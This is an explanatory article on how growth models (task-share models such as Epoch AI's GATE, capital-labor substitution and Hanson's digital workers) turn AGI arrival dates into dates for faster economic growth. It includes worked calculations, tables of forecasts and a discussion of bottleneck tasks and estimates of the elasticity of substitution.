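# Converting between AGI forecasts and economic growth forecasts with economic models

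## AI arrival dates, growth dates and the models between them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do all the work tasks that humans can do. Some forecasters estimate the year it will arrive. Others estimate how fast economies will grow, and some of them expect AI to push growth far beyond its historical rate. Converting one kind of forecast into the other requires a growth model, a set of equations linking the work of people and machines to economic output. The modeler enters an arrival date for AGI, calculates output year by year, and finds when growth passes a given rate. The modeler can also start with a growth forecast and work out the AI progress it implies.

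An AGI date is the year in which AI first meets a stated definition of AGI, even if few people use it yet. The date depends on the definition. The economist Tom Cunningham (2026), in *Taking AGI Literally*, counts an AI as AGI only if it can do every task that any human can do, including esoteric skills and, through a robot, physical work. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) instead gives dates for the full automation of coding and for superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI could reach both milestones before robots can do physical work such as mending a roof, so a forecaster who counts only cognitive work can reasonably give an earlier date.

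A growth date is the first year in which economic growth passes a stated threshold, such as 10 or 30 percent a year. The 30 percent threshold comes from the literature on "explosive growth", which Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) defined as growth of world output above that rate.

The gap is the growth date minus the AGI date. If AGI arrives in 2033 and growth first passes 30 percent in 2041, the gap is eight years. With a threshold of 10 percent, the growth date in the same scenario might be 2036, making the gap three years. The gap is negative if growth passes the threshold before AGI arrives, which could happen if AI that falls short of AGI does enough of the economy's work.

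Few people have forecast both dates. In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, Cunningham (2025) found many published forecasts of AI capabilities but far fewer of their effects on GDP, wages or asset prices. He noted that the October 2025 median forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting site, combined rapid AI progress with fairly flat economic variables. Anyone who believes both is implicitly assuming a long gap between AI's arrival and faster growth, or small economic effects from AI. Cunningham also suggested a milder explanation, that forecasters may disagree so much, or be so unsure, that a dramatic outcome doesn't show up in the median.

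### Growth rates and what they add up to

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year, not counting the materials and parts used up in making them. World output, or gross world product, is the total for all countries. Economists adjust for inflation before computing growth.

Income per person in a rich country normally grows about 2 percent a year. US growth has stayed near that rate for 150 years, according to the economist Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Electrification, antibiotics, airplanes and the personal computer did not change the long-run rate, according to Conversable Economist's commentary on Jones's essay, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). A country's total GDP also grows with its workforce, but in the United States workforce growth now adds little. Government and private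 forecasters typically expect total US growth of 2.0 percent a year in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a survey of economists, AI specialists and the public. For world output, the ordinary extrapolation is about 3 percent a year, which Open Philanthropy, the foundation that published Davidson's report, contrasted with possible explosive growth.

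Growth compounds, so small differences in the growth rate become large differences in output over time. An economy growing at an annual rate *g* is (1 + *g*)ⁿ times its original size after *n* years and doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 times |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.6 times |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 times |
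| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times |

Forecasters sometimes give a multiple instead of a growth rate, and the table converts between the two. Output that doubles in 15 years has grown at 4.7 percent a year, and output that rises tenfold in that time has grown at 16.6 percent. Individual economies have grown by more than 10 percent a year before. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put the peak rates of East Asian economies in the twentieth century at around 12 percent. At 30 percent annual growth, the world economy would double in under three years.

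A rise in the level of output differs from a lasting rise in its growth rate. An invention that makes the economy 7 percent larger over ten years adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth during that decade and nothing afterwards. Growth stays high only if something keeps raising output every year, by a larger absolute amount each time.

### The economist's terms in a bicycle workshop

In a hypothetical workshop, ten people build frames and ten build wheels, using some machines, and together they make 100 bicycles a week. After paying for materials, the workshop earns $50,000, of which $30,000 goes to wages. Its labor share, the fraction of income paid to workers, is 60 percent. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, an Anthropic Institute working paper by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), gives the same figure for the US economy.

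A production function gives the output for every combination of inputs, such as the number of bicycles a workshop can make with a given number of workers and machines. Economists write it as *Y* = *F*(*K*, *L*), where *Y* is output, *K* is capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) and *L* is labor. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020), a guide to the theory, assumes that doubling both inputs doubles output, as adding a second identical workshop would. Doubling only the machines less than doubles output, because the number of workers stays the same.

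Suppose the owner now rearranges the benches, and the same people with the same machines build 110 bicycles. The extra 10 percent is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital do not explain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the official US figures, describes productivity growth as the "unexplained portion" of the growth in output. Labor productivity is output per hour worked, which rises with better methods but also with more machines per worker. The two measures therefore give different numbers for the same economy. In Korinek and colleagues' baseline, a US economy without AI, TFP grows by 1 percent a year and output per worker by 1.67 percent.

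A task-based model divides production into many tasks and assigns each one to people or machines, whichever does it more cheaply. Automating a task means moving it from people to machines. The value of doing so depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one makes up for less of another. This elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity of one thing rises, relative to another, when its relative price falls by 1 percent. In Trammell and Korinek's example, the elasticity between bicycle frames and wheels is zero because a bicycle needs one frame and two wheels whatever they cost.

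If the elasticity is below one, the tasks are complements, so when a task becomes cheap, its share of total spending shrinks and the share spent on scarce tasks grows. Trammell and Korinek use the historical example of food, which people could not easily replace with other goods, so they spent a larger share of their income on it when it was much scarcer. Factory goods and handmade goods have an elasticity above one, so spending shifted toward factory goods as they became plentiful. For work tasks, Korinek and colleagues assume an elasticity of 0.5, though they note that published estimates fall on both sides of one.

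Suppose the workshop gets a machine that builds wheels at almost no cost. The ten wheel builders move to frames, and output doubles to 200 bicycles a week. Even if the machine then became a thousand times faster, output would not rise, because frame building is still scarce and limits output however cheap the wheels are. Jones calls such bottleneck tasks weak links. If machines could build frames too, the owner could double production by buying a second set of machines, without hiring anyone.

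### From capability to growth

The workshop contains, in miniature, a chain that every conversion between an AGI date and a growth date has to fill in:

1. Capability: AI can do a task.
2. Cost: doing the task with AI becomes cheap.
3. Use: firms adopt it.
4. Output: the economy produces more.
5. Reinvestment: people spend part of the extra output on more AI, machines and research, and this extends what AI can do or how much of it there is.

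Modelers often fix one of these links by assumption or leave it out. Korinek and colleagues write the links from capability to output as a single multiplication, which makes the chain easy to see with numbers. In their middle scenario, at the start of 2030, AI affects 30 percent of the tasks that people did before it arrived, counting each task by its share of wages. Firms use AI in 40 percent of the cases where those tasks come up. Each such use lowers the cost by 0.45 in logarithmic terms, or about 36 percent. Labor accounts for 0.6 of the economy. The approximate gain in TFP is

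0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032,

or about 3 percent (the exact solution of the model is 2.9 percent). GDP in that scenario is 8.3 percent higher than it would be without AI. The difference comes from capital. Automated tasks need machines to perform them, the capital stock grows by roughly 14 percent relative to its path without AI, and since capital earns 40 percent of income, that adds more than five points to output.

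The factors are multiplied together, so a low value for any one of them lowers the result. If AI could do every task but firms used it in only 10 percent of cases, the result would be a third of what it would be at 30 percent use. An AGI date determines only one of the factors.

The other terms in this field apply to particular links. Effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms, applies to capability and cost. Many AI modelers use it to predict which tasks AI will be able to do and when. The adoption lag applies to use, and is the time between AI being able to do a task at competitive cost and AI doing most of that task in the economy. The elasticity of substitution and bottleneck tasks determine how far output rises once firms have adopted AI. The labor share is used both to weight automated work when calculating that rise and to measure who receives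 the gains. A conditional forecast, such as a forecast of growth assuming rapid AI progress, takes capability as given and covers only the later links.

Reinvestment turns the chain into a loop, and it is the main reason some modelers expect explosive growth. A larger economy can build more chips, but it does not quickly produce more workers. Potlogea and Ho consider it the central lesson of the literature that society can accumulate AI labor much faster than human labor, and that the resulting workforce growth makes economic growth explosive across a range of standard models. Reinvestment also includes research spending, but in semi-endogenous growth theory new ideas get harder to find. Steady growth therefore needs ever more research input, and a single increase in research effort eventually raises the level of technology without permanently raising its growth rate.

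Korinek and colleagues include the research channel but set the path of AI capabilities outside the model, so extra output in their scenarios does not make AI itself more capable. They say their estimate of the effect through innovation is therefore probably a lower bound. *GATE* (2025), a simulation model from the research group Epoch AI, adds this feedback by having investment in computing power drive automation.

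### How far apart the forecasts are

Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (November 2025 version) collects fourteen forecasts of AI's effect on growth, most of them covering roughly the decade to 2035. The lowest is from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu and the highest is from Epoch AI. Estimates from the OECD, the investment bank Goldman Sachs, and the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh fall in between.

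| Forecast | Growth figure | Assumption about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | 0.07 point added to US TFP growth each year | Firms profitably automate 4.6% of tasks within ten years |
| OECD (2024) | 0.25 to 0.6 point added to US TFP growth each year | AI cuts the cost of the tasks it is used for by 30% |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | 1.5 points added to US labor productivity growth each year | Wide adoption of generative AI, without robotics |
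| Korinek and Suh (2024) | About 18% total growth a year | AI can do all tasks within 20 years |
| *GATE* | 30% total growth of world output a year by 2035 | Heavy investment makes most tasks automatable within two decades |

Over ten years, growth of 2 percent a year makes output 22 percent larger. Adding Goldman Sachs's 1.5 percentage points makes it 41 percent larger. Growth of 30 percent a year would make it almost fourteen times as large.

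The figures in Cunningham's summary table are not directly comparable. The table lists them all as extra growth, but the 18 and 30 percent figures are total growth rates, which include the 2 or 3 percent expected anyway. Estimates also depend on whether they measure TFP or labor productivity. The OECD's 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP correspond to 0.4 to 0.9 points of labor productivity, an increase of 50 to 60 percent. Corrections of this size matter for the lowest estimates in the table but barely change the gap between the lowest and the highest.

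Twelve of the fourteen forecasts are below 3 points of extra growth a year, and the other two are at 18 and 30 percent. Only those two are based on the assumption that AI will come to do all or nearly all work. Cunningham observed in his October 2025 essay that Acemoglu's calculation effectively assumes AI will not improve beyond its existing capabilities. The calculation includes no AGI date, so it cannot give a gap between AGI and faster growth, and its low result is not evidence about how the economy would respond to AGI. The high figures also need care because they are model results under chosen settings. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, has said that he does not personally expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

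Later comparisons have not narrowed the range. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (May 2026) found forecasts of AI's contribution from 0.1 to 30 percent a year and traced the disagreement to three questions: which jobs AI can automate, whether institutions will let the economy absorb it, and whether it can automate innovation. In September 2026 Korinek and colleagues covered part of that range by changing only the inputs to one model. Under modest assumptions, AI adds less than half a percentage point to US growth by 2030. Under extreme ones, in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by that year, growth reaches 15 percent, which falls in the gap in Cunningham's collection.

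## How growth models represent the arrival of AGI

Growth models contain workers, machines, tasks and prices, but no variable for AGI, so a modeler who wants to enter an AGI date has to express it as a change in one of the variables the model does have. That requires an economic definition of AGI. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) defines AGI as computing power being able to perform all economically valuable work. *Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2026), a commentary on that paper, commends the definition for allowing a rigorous debate about AGI's effects.

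Modelers have mostly represented the arrival of AGI in one of three ways. Some raise the share of tasks that AI can do until it reaches 100%. Others make machines a close substitute for labor as a whole, and still others add "digital workers" to the human workforce. Each approach requires different information from a capability forecaster, and the same AGI date can lead to different dates for when growth speeds up, depending on the approach.

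### The share of tasks AI can do

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) studied what would happen if AI let machines take over more and more of the tasks that people do. In a model of this type, the economy's tasks lie on a line from 0 to 1, and machines can do those up to a point *f*. AGI arrives when *f* reaches 1. The modeler needs the path of *f* over time, not just the date it reaches 1, because AI that can do half of all tasks already affects output.

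In *GATE*, the path of *f* depends on effective compute, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps). Three numbers link compute to tasks:

- The starting share, *f*₀, is the fraction of tasks that computers already do when the simulation begins.
- The full-automation requirement, *T*, is the effective compute needed to train an AI that can do every task.
- The FLOP gap, Δ, is the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) below *T* at which the share starts to rise.

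As long as compute is more than Δ orders of magnitude below *T*, the share stays at *f*₀. Once compute reaches *T*, the share is one. In between, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points. If compute is *d* orders of magnitude short of *T*, the share is

*f* = *f*₀ + (1 − *f*₀) × (Δ − *d*) / Δ

Suppose the starting share is 0.1 and the FLOP gap is six orders of magnitude. When compute reaches a thousandth of *T*, it has covered three of the six, so *f* = 0.1 + 0.9 × 3/6 = 0.55, and AI can do 55 percent of tasks. Each further tenfold increase in compute adds 15 percentage points, and the last one takes the share from 85 to 100 percent.

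Epoch AI sets *T* at 10^36.5 FLOP by default, a figure from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra. Cotra estimated training requirements by comparison with the human brain and with evolution. Her estimate was for "transformative" AI, which might arrive before AI can do every task, and Epoch AI allows values from 10^33 to 10^41. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly 11 orders of magnitude less than the default *T*. The default FLOP gap is 55 percent of that distance, or about six orders of magnitude. Epoch AI acknowledges having only weak evidence for the size of this gap.

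Epoch AI solves for the starting share that makes spending on computing the same fraction of GDP in the model as in the actual economy, so this share does not come from a count of tasks either. It therefore reflects the work that people already pay to have computers do, which may be much less than the work AI could do.

Tasks in GATE differ only in how much compute an AI needs to learn them. Epoch AI does not specify which real tasks need the most compute, and the list of tasks never changes. Trammell and Korinek warn in the 2025 revision of their guide that extrapolating from a list of today's job tasks may substantially underestimate the distance to full automation, because new and often more complex tasks keep appearing. But they also argue that people have a finite set of mental and physical abilities, so once machines can match all of them, machines can do any new task too. A forecast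 of when AI will match every human ability therefore fits *f* = 1 better than a forecast of when AI will complete every task on an existing list.

### When AI can do a task but costs too much

In GATE, training determines which tasks an AI can do. The amount of each task it does depends separately on the compute needed to run it. For each task, the model divides the compute available for running AI by the compute needed to match one human worker for a year. This gives the number of digital workers on that task, which the model adds to the number of people doing it. Restrepo does the same calculation in his conference slides, dividing compute by a requirement specific to each kind of work and adding the result to human labor.

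For a task at position *i* on the line from 0 to 1, GATE's running requirement per worker, with the default settings filled in, is

*R* = max(1, training compute the task needs / largest training run)² × 10^(15 + 9*i*) FLOP a year

The minimum compute needed to run one digital worker rises from 10^15 FLOP a year for the easiest task to 10^24 for the hardest. The low figure is based on software that reads printed characters, and the high figure is somewhat above an estimate for the human brain. At the start of 2025, a dollar's worth of AI chips performed about 10^18 FLOP a year, so one digital worker needed a tenth of a cent's worth of chips for the easiest task and $1 million's worth for the hardest. Epoch AI considers the brain-based figure uncertain by a factor of 100 in either direction, which puts the range for the hardest task at $10,000 to $100 million.

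At these rates, AI software that can do a job could still supply few workers, because compute is limited. Epoch AI estimates that all the compute available for running AI at the start of 2025 was about 10^28 FLOP a year. That could run 10,000 digital workers on the hardest task, compared with 3.6 billion human workers worldwide.

The squared term is a penalty for using an undertrained model. AI can compensate for too little training by running for longer, for instance by reasoning through more steps, but in GATE's default settings, making up for a tenfold shortfall in training takes 100 times the running compute. GATE caps this extra running compute at a factor of 100,000, which can make up for a training shortfall of at most 2.5 orders of magnitude.

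The cap affects the AGI date. AI can do every task once the largest training run reaches 10^34 FLOP, rather than 10^36.5, because running the model 100,000 times longer makes up the difference. AI then meets the definition of AGI, but a digital worker on the hardest task needs $100 billion of chips at early 2025 prices. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), conservatively estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, the $100 billion would fall to $1 million in a little over eight years.

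Even then, people would use the AI only where its work was worth the cost. The value of a task rises as it becomes scarce relative to everything else, so an expensive digital worker can become worthwhile without getting cheaper.

### From an AGI date to a compute requirement

To convert a forecast year for AGI into a value for *T*, a modeler needs to know how fast compute will grow. Genewein and colleagues multiply three annual trends: computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware by 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. The product is about 11, which they round down to tenfold annual growth in effective compute, though they stress that it could be significantly larger or smaller. The compute used in the largest training runs, before any adjustment for better algorithms, has grown about fourfold a year.

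Suppose a forecaster expects AGI at the start of 2035, ten years after GATE's simulation begins. If effective training compute grows tenfold a year from 5 × 10^25 FLOP, then *T* must be about 5 × 10^35. If it grows only fourfold a year, the same date implies a *T* of about 5 × 10^31, ten thousand times lower. (The allowance for longer running raises both figures by the same factor.)

The calculation can also be reversed to get a date from a growth rate. With the default *T* and the full allowance for longer running, AI can do every task after 8.3 years of tenfold growth a year, in spring 2033. With fourfold growth a year, it takes 13.8 years, until late 2038.

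Compute growth also determines how long the period of partial automation lasts. The table uses the illustrative function above, with a starting share of 0.1 and a FLOP gap of six.

| Compute relative to *T* | Tasks AI can do | Years before AGI, tenfold growth | Years before AGI, fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 10% | 6 | 10 |
| One ten-thousandth | 40% | 4 | 6.6 |
| One thousandth | 55% | 3 | 5 |
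| One tenth | 85% | 1 | 1.7 |
| Equal | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Two forecasters can agree on the AGI date and still disagree about how many tasks AI will be able to do before then. Adding a date for a second milestone resolves this by determining the FLOP gap. For example, someone who expects AI to be able to do 55 percent of tasks in 2030 and all of them in 2033, with compute growing tenfold a year, has implicitly chosen a FLOP gap of six orders of magnitude.

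In GATE itself, a planner divides output between consumption, chips, research and ordinary capital to make people as well off as possible over time. The planner's spending on chips and research determines how fast compute grows, so the AGI date is partly an output of the model. To reproduce a forecaster's date, the modeler has to try different values of *T* until *f* reaches one in the right year.

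If the modeler makes chip factories more expensive to build and leaves *T* unchanged, AGI arrives later, even though the assumed difficulty of AGI is the same. To keep the AGI date fixed, the modeler has to lower *T*. The two procedures can give different gaps for the same change in factory costs.

A single compute number may also fail to represent some obstacles. *GATE* leaves out the supply of training data, and its documentation cites research suggesting that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training beyond 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. By default, algorithms in the model can become at most 10,000 times more efficient, so a training run of 10^34 effective FLOP would need at least 10^30 actual FLOP, which is within that range.

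### Machines as a substitute for labor as a whole

A simpler approach does away with tasks. Output comes from capital and labor, and AGI changes how easily one replaces the other. The elasticity of substitution between the two is currently no higher than one, according to the evidence that Trammell and Korinek review, so adding machines without making workers more productive brings diminishing gains. They call AI transformative if it makes capital a close enough substitute for labor to drive growth on its own. In the extreme case machines and people are interchangeable, and the production function becomes a sum:

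*Y* = *AK* + *BL*

Here *A* is the output of a unit of capital working alone, and *B* is the output of a worker. If the economy can turn output into machines, *A* is also the number of new machines one machine can build in a year.

The forecaster has to supply only the year of the switch, but the modeler also needs *A*, which a forecast of AI capabilities does not contain. A technical note on catch-up growth from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) shows how much growth depends on *A*. Under full automation, with no other limits on production, the growth rate is the share of output invested, times *A* (the annual output per dollar of machines), minus the rate at which machines wear out. If people invest 30 percent of output, a dollar of machines yields 50 cents a year and 5 percent of machines wear out each year, growth is 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 10 percent. If a dollar of machines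 yields a dollar a year instead, growth is 25 percent. Both economies have AGI, but neither passes the 30 percent threshold.

This approach omits the period before the switch. A task-based model covers that period and reaches the same end point, since AI that can do every task makes capital and labor perfect substitutes. It also shows that machines and people can become interchangeable before AI can do every task. Suppose AI can do 90 percent of tasks and each machine can do one person's work on them. If there are more than nine machines per person, machines do all the automatable work and people do the remaining 10 percent. If there are only five, some people still do work that AI could do. Adding a machine then frees one person from that work, as if the two were perfect substitutes, but only while machines stay scarce. Trammell and Korinek credit this result to Korinek and Suh, who showed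 that it occurs when automation outpaces the building of machines.

Trammell and Korinek also treat the automation of production and the automation of research as separate changes to the equations. AGI as usually defined could automate both, but a modeler who adds it only to the production function is assuming that people still do the research.

### Digital workers

Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) keeps the ordinary production function but defines labor as the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them. Ordinary computers, which make people more productive, are a separate input. Investors start building machine workers when the wage such a machine would earn covers its cost. Hanson wrote that "there is no special date" on which anyone invents machine intelligence, because computers get cheaper gradually.

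His main example shows where the extra growth comes from. Labor has a weight of 0.25 in production, ordinary computers 0.02 and other capital 0.5. General technology improves by 1 percent a year, the human population grows by 1.5 percent, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous decline of about 35 percent a year. Before machine workers are worth building, growth is

(0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3 percent

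Afterwards, labor's weight of 0.25 moves from the slowly growing human population to the rapidly cheapening computers:

(0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45 percent

The economy then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. The faster growth rate is compounded continuously and comes to 57 percent over a full year. Hanson assumed that investors can build machines instantly and that machines never wear out, which makes the jump faster than it could be in practice. On the other hand, he kept the rate of technological progress fixed when growth sped up.

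In the simplest version of the model, all jobs become open to machines at the same time. Hanson also worked out a gradual version, in which people's advantage over computers varies from job to job. If that advantage is three times as large in the 75th percentile job as in the 25th, and output per person grows by 22 percent a year, machines go from doing a quarter of job types to doing three quarters in four years.

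A modeler using this approach needs a forecast of what a machine worker costs and how quickly that cost falls, but does not directly use the date when AI first becomes able to do all work. In a simple version from Trammell and Korinek, robots can do everything a person can, at a fixed price, but investors build them only once there is enough ordinary equipment per worker that another robot is a better investment than more equipment. If capital earns a third of income, that happens when capital per worker exceeds half the price of a robot.

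*GATE* starts with $450 trillion of capital and 3.6 billion workers, or about $125,000 of capital per worker. A robot that costs $250,000 and does one person's work would therefore be barely worth building. If the robot cost $1 million, capital per worker would first have to quadruple, which would take 70 years at 2 percent growth a year. If the robot's price also fell by 10 percent a year, the wait would be about 11 years. In all these cases the machines can do all human work from the start, so AGI has already arrived by the capability definition, and only cost delays its use.

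In Restrepo's model, people may keep doing some of the work that is not essential to growth, even though AGI could do it.

### An AI that does all remote work but no physical work

Suppose that from January 2033, AI can do any work that a person can do through a computer, but cannot cook, nurse or mend a roof. Many forecasters would call this AGI. Trammell and Korinek would too, because they define AGI as the ability to perform all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans, but their results for full automation also apply to physical production. In the Anthropic Institute's scenarios from Korinek and colleagues, AI automates only cognitive work. The calculations below are based on the assumption that this remote work makes up 55 percent of all work.

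In a task-share model, *f* reaches 0.55 in January 2033. Under the illustrative function above, compute is then a thousandth of *T*, and full automation follows in 2036 if compute grows tenfold a year, or in 2038 if it grows fourfold. Setting *f* to one in 2033 would therefore automate roofing three to five years too early. The 2036 and 2038 dates are also doubtful, because they assume that robots need only more training compute to mend roofs. *GATE* does not separate cognitive from manual tasks, and according to its documentation, digital workers may follow different rules in the physical world. Genewein and colleagues leave progress in robotics out of their forecasts. It would be safer to hold *f* at 0.55 until a separate robotics forecast justifies raising it. Epoch AI describes a setting that can do this by limiting the share of tasks that AI can ever automate.

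A model in which machines replace labor as a whole shows no change in January 2033, because the economy still needs physical workers. The modeler has to split labor into remote and physical work, and treat physical work as an input that investment cannot increase. In Trammell and Korinek's formula for such a case, long-run growth equals TFP growth divided by the fixed input's share of income. The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between the fixed input and everything else. Today labor as a whole is the fixed input. With a labor share of 60 percent and TFP growth of 1 percent, the formula gives growth of 1.67 percent per worker, the same as in Korinek and colleagues' baseline. If machines take over the remote 55 percent of labor, physical workers' share of income is 27 percent, and growth rises to 3.7 percent. If machines took over the physical work too and land became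 the only fixed input, with 5 percent of income, growth would be 20 percent. With an elasticity below one, the remaining physical work would limit growth more.

In Hanson's model, remote digital workers start to affect growth when they become cheaper than the people they replace, which could be later than January 2033. Hanson considered a similar case, in which customers insist on human service for some jobs. If those jobs make up a fifth of labor's weight, the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. Raising their share to 45 percent, to match the physical work in this example, gives growth of about 21 percent over a full year.

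Hanson's model gives 21 percent growth and the other calculation gives 3.7 percent, though both consider the same AI and use an elasticity of one. The results differ mostly because of prices. In Hanson's model, the price of computers halves every two years, so a given investment buys more and more digital workers. In the other calculation, a dollar always buys the same amount of machinery. With a growth threshold of 10 percent, the remote-work AI is enough to reach the threshold in Hanson's model but not in the other. With a threshold of 30 percent, it is not enough in either, and the gap between the AI's arrival and 30 percent growth cannot be calculated without a forecast for robots.

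## Why automating most tasks differs from automating all of them

The growth rates of 3.7 and 21 percent for an AI that does all remote work but no physical work both depend on an elasticity of substitution of one. At that value, a growing supply of remote work can keep raising output forever, even if roofers and nurses become no more numerous or productive. With an elasticity below one, even an unlimited supply of remote work raises output only to a finite level. Output stays there until machines can do physical work too, or people get better at it.

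Economists call a version of this problem Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. A string quartet takes four musicians as long to play as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker now makes many times more. Musicians' pay has had to rise with factory pay to keep people entering the profession, so concerts have become expensive compared with manufactured goods. As productivity rises in some industries, more of the economy's spending and workers shift to industries where it hasn't. Aghion, Jones and Jones apply the idea to AI and suggest that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In Jones's example, a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

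### The ceiling on output

How much can output rise if machines make some tasks unlimited and leave the rest to people? The answer is easiest to derive with an elasticity of 0.5 and an economy in which labor is the only input. Let *X* be the quantity of each task, starting at 1. At this elasticity, total output *Y* is the harmonic mean of the task quantities:

1/*Y* = the average of 1/*X* over all tasks

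Output starts at 1. If a fraction *f* of tasks becomes unlimited, 1/*X* falls to zero for those tasks and stays at 1 for the others. The average of 1/*X* is then 1 − *f*, so output is 1/(1 − *f*). If half of all tasks become unlimited, output doubles.

This assumes displaced workers stay idle. If they move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − *f*) times as much labor, which multiplies output by 1/(1 − *f*) again. With half of all tasks unlimited, output rises fourfold in total.

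For any elasticity *s* below one, the same steps give a ceiling of

(1 − *f*)^(−1/(1 − *s*)) if displaced workers move, and

(1 − *f*)^(−*s*/(1 − *s*)) if they stop working.

The fraction *f* weights each task by its share of total wages before automation. *GATE* has settings for the same two extremes, where displaced workers either move smoothly to other tasks or leave the labor force permanently.

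| Tasks that become unlimited | *s* = 0.3, workers stop | *s* = 0.3, workers move | *s* = 0.5, workers stop | *s* = 0.5, workers move | *s* = 0.7, workers stop | *s* = 0.7, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 times | 1.16 times | 1.11 times | 1.23 times | 1.28 times | 1.42 times |
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2.7 times | 2 times | 4 times | 5 times | 10 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 27 times | 10 times | 100 times | 215 times | 2,150 times |

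Automating 100 percent of tasks removes the ceiling on output, because no scarce task is left. The last few percent therefore matter far more than the first few. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, going from 0 to 10 percent automation raises the ceiling by 23 percent, while going from 90 to 99 percent multiplies it by 100.

The assumption about what displaced workers do can matter as much as the elasticity, and the smallest published estimates don't let workers move to other tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if some tasks became unlimited and nothing else changed. Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP, so unlimited software would raise output by about 2 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 1 percent at their preferred value of 0.3. They also consider unlimited cognitive labor, assuming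 that cognitive work makes up half of all labor and a third of GDP. At an elasticity of 0.3, output rises by only 18 or 19 percent. But if the cognitive workers all took up physical work, doubling the labor available for it, output in the same production function would rise by 48 percent, with no extra buildings or machines.

Conversable Economist cites a similar figure from the published version of Jones's essay, where replacing all cognitive labor raises GDP by 19 percent. In that version, cognitive labor makes up half of all inputs instead of a third. The formula without movement gives 19 percent for that case if the elasticity is 0.2.

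### How fast the ceiling rises

The ceiling is a level of output, so the growth rate depends on how quickly the economy reaches it. A fourfold rise in output means growth of about 15 percent a year if it takes 10 years, but under 5 percent if it takes 30. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the elasticity and that AI will eventually do half of all work, but still disagree about whether growth will ever reach 10 percent.

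The speed of automation can be measured by how long it takes for people's share of tasks to halve. If displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, each halving multiplies the ceiling by 4 at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 2.7 at an elasticity of 0.3. For the ceiling to rise by 10 percent a year, people's share has to halve every 15 years at an elasticity of 0.5, or every 10 years at 0.3. For it to rise by 30 percent a year, the share has to halve every 5.3 or 3.8 years, respectively.

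This also explains how automation can continue for centuries without speeding up growth. Aghion and colleagues show that if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, growth can settle at a constant rate. If that fraction is *x*, the growth rate is

*g* = *x* / (1 − *s*)

Capital's share of income can also stabilize. Automating more tasks raises that share, but each automated task gets cheaper, which lowers it, and the two effects can offset each other. In such an economy, humans always have some tasks left, however long automation continues. For AI to become able to do all of them by an AGI date a decade or two away, *x* would have to rise well above its historical value.

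### Estimates of the elasticity

There is little evidence on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily one task replaces another. Jones and Tonetti infer it from studies of the elasticity between capital and labor. When wages rise, firms can use more of what machines already make, and they can also give machines tasks that people used to do. The elasticity between capital and labor includes both responses, while the elasticity between tasks includes only the first, so the capital-labor elasticity is an upper bound on the task elasticity.

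Jones and Tonetti cite three sources for that upper bound. Gechert and colleagues (2022) survey the literature and find an average of 0.3, Young (2025) finds 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval (2021) find 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 but report some estimates above one. Even between 0.3 and 0.7, the ceiling for automating half of all tasks varies from 2.7 to 10 times current output.

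Jones and Tonetti also point out that the share of US business income that goes to computers and other information technology fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently, even though a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing easily replaced other inputs, its share should have grown as it got cheaper.

That is good evidence for an elasticity below one, but weak evidence for a value as low as 0.3. If the price of computing fell a hundredfold over that period and computers kept doing the same tasks, an elasticity of 0.3 would have cut their share of income by about 96 percent. Their share actually fell by about 30 percent, which under the same assumptions would imply an elasticity of about 0.9. But computers also took over new tasks in those years, which would have held their share up, so the true elasticity could be much lower, though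 the decline alone isn't enough to determine how much.

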